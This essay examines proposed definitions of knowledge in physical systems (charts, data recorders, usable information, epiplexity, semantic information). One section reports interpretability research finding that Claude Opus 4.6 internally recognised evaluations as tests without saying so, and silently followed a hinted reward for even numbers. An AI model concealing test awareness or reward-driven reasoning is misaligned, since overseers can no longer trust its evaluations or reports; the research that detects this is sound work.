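To use invented numbers, suppose the two kinds of iron are equally common, and the right treatment yields ten ploughs and the wrong one four. The smith averages seven ploughs without the paper and makes ten with it, a gain of three. If someone swaps the iron after he has read the paper, he makes only four, while a smith who had read the correct symbol would have made ten. So the paper gives him more options but also makes him vulnerable to the kind of swap in Flint's test. Both effects come from letting his treatment depend on the iron, which largely explains why knowledge should reduce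 robustness.

Wentworth's model also allows for unused knowledge. A chart that shows a reef lets a helmsman steer differently in worlds with and without the reef, even if he never looks at the chart. Whether the chart relaxes the constraint depends on what he could do with it.

A longer comment on Flint's post proposes a definition of this possibility. Suppose a helmsman is using a chart to reach a village on time. Changing the chart changes how he steers, and without it he would arrive on time from a smaller range of starting conditions. Seeing the coast as well wouldn't help him much, but it would help a great deal if he had no chart. These last two conditions are meant to show that the chart takes the place of a view of the coast. On this definition, a sunken ship's chart contains knowledge if some small change, such as moving it aboard the helmsman's ship, would lead him to use it in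 this way.

I think this is the most promising repair, because the chart would have helped a helmsman whether or not the storm destroyed it. But the commenter noted that a helmsman on the other side of the world has no use for this chart, and that making him use it would require changing his goal as well as moving the chart. The definition therefore has to say which readers, with which goals, we may imagine.

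It also has to explain why the chart differs from the data recorder. Another comment points out that Flint's argument about the visitor applies equally to the recorder, since we could open it up and find accurate recordings. Both have knowledge if being accurate and available to a visitor is enough, and neither does if nobody's use of them counts.

### Knowledge that a language model does not state

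Flint's ship is imaginary, but researchers have found something similar in language models. As a model processes text, it represents each piece internally as a long list of numbers, called an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its activations in words and a second copy to reconstruct each activation from the description alone. Training rewarded the pair for accurate reconstructions, and the trained pairs recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

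They used this method to find out whether Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They took transcripts from sixteen evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, and obtained descriptions of the model's activations at fifty random points in each transcript. An automated grader flagged a transcript if any of its fifty descriptions indicated that the model thought it was in a test. A separate grader checked whether the model had said so. To check the first grader, two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with it 97% of the time.

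The descriptions indicated awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the sixteen evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the rate was 16% on a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, and 26% on a popular set of programming problems. It was below 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

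The researchers couldn't check directly what the model believed, so they changed things that ought to affect it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although some of the differences were within the noise. They also added or subtracted an activation pattern associated with being tested. On all six evaluations where they tried both, measured awareness rose when they added the pattern and fell when they subtracted it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the percentages are useful only for comparisons. In one evaluation, the method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, apparently because fifty random points could easily miss the relevant passage.

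I am less sure that all of this was the examined model's own knowledge. The descriptions sometimes contain false details, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work showing that tools of this kind often report their own knowledge rather than the examined model's. Perhaps an activation recorded only that a question was in the style of a certain exam, and the describing copy inferred that this was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this is less likely than if they had questioned the model afterwards, because the describing copy sees one activation at a time and not the whole conversation. The model's silence also doesn't show that it made no use of what it knew. In another experiment, they asked the same model for an odd number. When its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward, it nearly always gave an even number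 and never mentioned the reward.

An earlier experiment avoids the first of these problems by using questions with known answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three fairly small models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book, and sampled a thousand answers to each. They then trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's activations whether a proposed answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model had not produced it in any of the thousand samples.

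This is close to the case of the unused chart. The model's activations distinguished the right answer from the wrong ones, but the model didn't use the distinction to give that answer. The classifier did use it, as the helmsman would use the chart, though Gekhman and colleagues first had to train the classifier on about 2,000 other questions.

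## Is knowledge relative to a reader, a goal or the effort of decoding?

If the sunken ship's chart is knowledge because a helmsman could have used it, the definition of knowledge has to mention a helmsman. Several commenters on Flint's posts thought a condition of this kind was unavoidable. They kept the correspondence between a region and its environment, and added conditions about who reads the region, how hard it is to read and what the reading is for.

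### Readers

Chris Leong argued that a collection of particles represents something only within an interpretive frame, a way of reading configurations as facts. Whether a piece of storage contains knowledge therefore depends on the frames available around it. One frame can emulate others, as when a person tries several codes on a message until one works. Leong suggested looking for the simplest frame that interprets a system as representing certain facts, and he doubted that knowledge independent of any goal would have a neat definition.

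Flint granted that knowledge exists with respect to a goal. But he asked whether there was no objective difference between an ordinary rock from outer space and an alien artefact that carries deep facts about the universe in a form any intelligent species could decode. He developed the example in a follow-up post outside the sequence, where the artefact carries a theory of spaceship design. It starts with literal pictures that introduce simple concepts. These concepts are used to explain how to read a more finely printed section, which explains how to read a finer one, and so on up to the theory. Flint compared the artefact with a data recorder that has drifted through the cosmos and gathered enough measurements for a sufficiently intelligent mind to derive the same theory. The recorder almost certainly corresponds to reality in more detail. Neither object can predict anything by itself,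 and a clever enough reader could get the same predictions from both.

In the same post, Flint considers some ways of adding a reader to the definition of knowledge. If knowledge required the ability to make predictions, a chemistry textbook would contain none, because it doesn't produce answers to questions. If knowledge were a map together with a decoder, the amount of knowledge in an object would depend on the decoder. A superintelligence might work out chemistry from an ordinary rock, and the rock would then contain as much knowledge as the textbook. Flint also rejects making knowledge relative to a particular recipient. Humans could probably decode the recorder given enough time, so it would contain knowledge for us after all. He asks whether this approach would also remove the objective difference between a painstaking account of a battle and a book of careless just-so stories about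 it.

Knowledge can be relative to a reader and still be objective. A car's speed is relative to whatever one measures it against, but its speed relative to the road is still a fact. It can likewise be a fact that a certain reader learns more about the battle from the careful account. If the stories have no connection with what happened, no reader can learn about the battle from them. The artefact also differs objectively from the recorder, because many kinds of reader can learn its theory from it with little work. Stating this difference requires a range of possible readers, but they don't have to exist inside the container. Choosing the range is harder. It can't include every possible reader, because it would then include the superintelligence that reads chemistry from a rock.

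### The effort of decoding

One commenter proposed measuring a region's knowledge about X by the number of yes-or-no questions about X that an observer can answer confidently after getting access to the region. The observer starts out knowing nothing about X and can spend only a fixed amount of effort. By this definition, the orbiting rock would have very little knowledge of human affairs, because reading it would take an enormous amount of work.

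Flint thought the limit on effort was "really spot on", and tried it on four sources of chemical knowledge:

1. a chemistry textbook
2. the journal papers from which one could in principle work out everything in the textbook
3. the raw experimental data behind the papers
4. the apparatus and materials with which one could collect the data.

In his view, each source can answer more questions than the one before it but takes more effort to use. A limit on effort therefore favours the textbook, though only for some questions. Anyone who has the materials can easily weigh a particular object. But someone with a goal is more likely to ask which series of reactions will make a particular molecule, and that is much faster to find in the textbook. So the definition needs an account of which questions matter, as well as a measure of effort.

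Chloe Thompson, another commenter, tried to supply the measure. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x, and K(x|r) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it can also consult r. If x is a fact about the environment and r is the configuration of the region, Thompson proposed that the region's knowledge of x is

K(x) − K(x|r).

Thompson ignored physical obstacles, such as a safe around the map, because a chart at the bottom of the ocean should still count. Her measure also excludes the lump of soil that counted as a map when the tester could pair its grains with the coastline in any way. A program that reads the coastline from the soil has to contain the pairing, which takes about as many bits as the coastline, so having the soil doesn't make the program shorter. And since x and r are single strings, the measure doesn't require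 anyone to decide what varies between runs. However, a dot placed on a map at random counts as knowledge if it happens to land in the right place. Thompson welcomed this because it would let us assess a rock that arrived from space with an inscription, without knowing how the inscription got there.

Thompson withdrew the proposal when she realised that she had confused a program's length with its running time. Suppose x is the smaller of two prime numbers with a thousand digits each, and r is their product. A very short program can find x by trying every possible divisor of r, so K(x|r) is tiny and by this measure r contains nearly complete knowledge of x. But the program would run for far longer than the age of the universe. A program that decodes the orbiting rock might also be short but hopelessly slow. She also found that her measure, averaged over many cases, is close to ordinary mutual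 information, which Flint had already rejected.

Flint found a related problem in a definition of inference by David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute. Under this definition, a system infers a property of the world if, for each value the property can have, there is a question that the system answers correctly in every possible universe where it asks it. The correct answer is "yes" if the property has that value and "no" otherwise. But someone outside the universe decides which physical events count as questions and answers.

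Flint's counterexample is a video camera in his house, and the property is how sleepy he is on a scale from 0 to 255. The brightness of the top-left pixel, also from 0 to 255, is read as the question "is his sleepiness exactly this number?" The answer is "yes" if a separate, perfect model estimates the same number from the whole image. The camera then satisfies the definition, although all the understanding is in the rule for reading it. Flint suggested measuring the complexity of the simplest circuit that could read the answers from the system. Knowledge would accumulate as that complexity fell.

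### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the limit on the reader inside the definition of information. They represent a reader by a set V of prediction rules. Each rule f takes a configuration x of the region, or nothing at all (written ∅), and assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y, the thing the reader wants to predict. The reader can always choose to ignore x. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average penalty under the best available rule:

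H_V(Y|X) = the smallest average of log₂(1/f[x](y)) over all rules f in V.

The usable information is the amount by which seeing the region reduces this uncertainty:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible rule, usable information is the same as mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but almost none of it is usable by a reader who can't break the code. Decrypting them creates usable information but can't increase the mutual information, because of the data processing inequality.

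For example, suppose an object is equally likely to be in the left or right half of the container. A computer's memory holds two random bits that match if the object is on the left and differ if it is on the right. Together they carry one bit of mutual information about the object. But a reader whose rules can use only one memory cell learns nothing, because each bit alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 wherever the object is. If the computer then compares the two bits and writes the result in a third cell, the mutual information is still one bit, but the usable information for this reader rises from zero to one bit.

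The computer that turned its footage into a model overnight did the same thing on a larger scale, so what it gained can count as knowledge under this definition. The modeller can also rank above the data recorder, and a textbook above a rock, for readers without the time or skill to do the analysis themselves.

It even distinguishes a satellite tracker that has found the satellite from one that strongly indicates the wrong place. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, which is negative when a reader would have done better to ignore the input. Suppose the tracker's memory leads a reader to give place five a probability of 90% and divide the rest equally among the other seven places. Without the memory, the reader would give each place a probability of one-eighth. If the satellite is at place five, the reader gains log₂(0.9/0.125), or about 2.8 bits. If it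 is at place two, the reader loses about 3.1 bits.

V is only a set of functions, so the definition doesn't treat agents as basic ingredients of the world. But someone still has to choose V, Y and the probabilities. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) considers a reader that can use only linear rules, which predict from weighted sums. Such a reader may find little usable information in a representation that contains a lot of it in a more complicated form. An engineer who chose V to match her own tools could miss information that the robot vacuum was able to use. It would be better to base V on what the rest of the vacuum can compute, but then she has to know which parts of it read the memory. That is in tension with Flint's requirement that a definition presuppose no structure inside the region.

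The definition also keeps the odd result that an object gains knowledge of the computer that scans it. The usable information is three bits in both directions here, though the two amounts can differ in other cases. Anyone who sees that the object is at place five can easily predict that the memory will record that position.

### Structure and noise

Flint thought that a string describing the most fundamental laws of physics would have high Kolmogorov complexity, as a random string does. He asked Leong, in what he called his core question, why the laws give power to an agent who receives them when the random string gives none.

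Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, supply part of an answer. They consider an observer who has to describe some data X as briefly as possible, using a program P that runs within a time limit T. The program assigns probabilities to the possible data, and the total cost in bits is

|P| + the average of log₂(1/P(X)),

where |P| is the length of the program. The second term is the cost of specifying the data once one has the program's predictions. For the program with the lowest total cost, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X), and the second is its time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). Epiplexity measures the structure that the observer can find, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random.

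| Data | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| n fair coin flips | n | About n | Close to zero |
| 0101… or 1010…, equally likely | 1 | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| n pseudorandom bits made from a k-bit seed | k | Almost n | Close to zero |

The pseudorandom bits come from a short program that expands a secret seed into a long sequence. Without the seed, no fast program can distinguish the sequence from coin flips, so for an observer with limited computing time it contains a lot of noise and almost no structure.

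Epiplexity can also increase through computation. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned from the rules of its games by playing against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, so on the usual measures the trained network contains little information, yet it plays at a superhuman level. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from such training, roughly by adding up how much worse the network's predictions were at each step than at the end.

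This separates the laws of physics from a random string, but it doesn't explain why the laws are powerful. Newton's laws take fewer bits to state than the irregular verbs of many languages, and epiplexity counts bits of program regardless of how useful they are. Finzi and colleagues note that it doesn't measure whether the structure matters for any particular task. Epiplexity is also a property of the data, regardless of what a machine has done with them. The recorder's footage scores highly because an observer could learn a lot from it. The structure also need not match anything outside the data, so the just-so stories about the battle could contain as much structure as the careful account.

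Finzi and colleagues also define versions of both quantities for a program that can consult a fixed string, which suggests a way to repair Thompson's measure. Let X be the behaviour of a household on days that no machine has filmed, and let r be the contents of a machine's memory. The machine's knowledge would be the number of bits that r saves in describing X within the time limit:

[S_T(X) + H_T(X)] − [S_T(X|r) + H_T(X|r)].

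A memory with a good model of the household would make the program the observer needs much shorter. Raw footage would shorten it less, unless T were long enough to build a model from the footage. This would give the right answers about the recorder and the modeller without specifying a goal. But it works only because X leaves out the days the recorder filmed, and someone has to choose both X and T.

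The idea that knowing involves discarding detail predates Flint's post. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske distinguishes two ways a signal can carry a piece of information. A photograph of a cup of coffee shows that there is coffee in the cup, but also how much there is and how dark it is. The sentence "there is coffee in the cup" carries the same information without those details. Dretske calls the photograph's form analog and the sentence's digital, and he thinks cognition converts analog information into digital form. By this standard, the recorder doesn't yet know anything, however much it stores.

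Dretske is also an exception to Flint's complaint that philosophers all begin with subjects. He begins with signals, which carry information whether or not anyone receives it. He then defines knowledge as belief caused by information, and beliefs as internal structures that have digital content and help to control behaviour. The subject comes last and is built from physical parts, much as Flint would want. But on Dretske's account, a signal carries the information that something is so only if the signal makes it certain, given what the receiver already knows, so the satellite tracker, which combines noisy readings, would never know where the satellite was. And because beliefs have to help control behaviour, an unread chart isn't knowledge by itself, although the sailors who drew it might know the coast.

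### Goals

Flint's carving of the moon's path is useful for little except predicting the moon, while a textbook on Newtonian mechanics also helps with cannonballs, bridges and tides. The carving falls short of the textbook because of this difference in usefulness, not because of how easy either is to read. Flint told one commenter that he had come to see usefulness for some goal as a large part of what knowledge is.

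This commenter wanted to start from the basic definition that "knowledge is just mutual information" and build up to more demanding kinds. The proposal defines a goal predicate as a condition that a situation either satisfies or doesn't. Mutual information is accessible with respect to a goal if gaining it makes an object better able to pursue that goal. Suppose something happens near a sleeping person and slightly rearranges some of their cells. The cells then carry information about the event, but if the person never notices, that information isn't accessible with respect to any significant goal of theirs. The commenter also allowed for know-how in simple objects, such as a screw that "knows how" to fit a threaded hole. Flint liked this part because it might avoid the need to define goal-directedness, but he objected that the proposal as a whole now needed a definition of a goal predicate.

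The gap is serious because all information helps with some goal. For example, the goal could be that a certain electron in the computer's metal case is excited if and only if the object is at place five. Light from the object may help the case meet this goal, which would make the information in the case accessible after all. The commenter could reply that this goal isn't significant, but the proposal has no rule for deciding which goals are.

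Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, object to any theory that assigns goals from outside. The information then has meaning for the scientist who chose the goal, and not for the system itself. They use the system's own continued existence instead. Their test compares what happens to the system normally with what happens after someone scrambles the correlations between the system and its environment. They measure how well the system persists by its viability, which is the negative of its entropy after a chosen period. The value of its information is

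viability with the correlations − viability without them.

Their main example is a bird that has hidden food and remembers where. If we move such birds to random places, they can't find their food and are more likely to die. To use invented numbers, suppose a bird has a 90% chance of surviving the year with its memories and 50% without them. If we treat a living bird as one state and a dead one as 1,024 equally likely states of decay, the entropy is about 1.5 bits with the memories and 6 bits without them, so the memories are worth about 4.5 bits. Rocks swapped between fields crumble no faster, so the value for them is close to zero. It is also low for hurricanes, which last about as long when moved to another patch of warm ocean under cool air.

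Kolchinsky and Wolpert also separate useful information from the rest. They look for the scrambling that removes as much information as possible without reducing viability, and call what remains semantic information. Suppose the bird remembers three bits about which of eight trees holds its food and two bits about the colour of the bark. If its survival depends on knowing the exact tree but not the colour, three of the five bits are semantic.

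This rightly attributes no knowledge to the orbiting rock or the data recorder, because neither the photon marks nor the footage helps its owner to survive. It also doesn't refer to agents. But it attributes no knowledge to the alien artefact or the chemistry textbook either, since both would last just as long with nonsense printed on them. The sailing ship's chart has no value if the storm will sink the ship whatever the chart shows. The robot vacuum is a worse case for Flint's purposes. Its body holds together equally well on or off, so its model of human psychology might not count as knowledge unless it used the model to avoid being scrapped.

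The tester also has to choose the boundary of the system, the period and the initial probabilities. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing them to maximise the amount of semantic information, which might make it possible to find agents in a physical system automatically. That would be very useful to someone who had only the container and the laws of physics, but this method would find only agents whose information helps them to persist. A guided missile uses information about its target's location to steer towards it, then explodes on arrival. Scrambling that information could make the missile last longer, so the information would have negative value. Yet Flint's first requirement is that anything with goal-directed influence over the future must accumulate knowledge, and the missile has such influence because of its information about the target.
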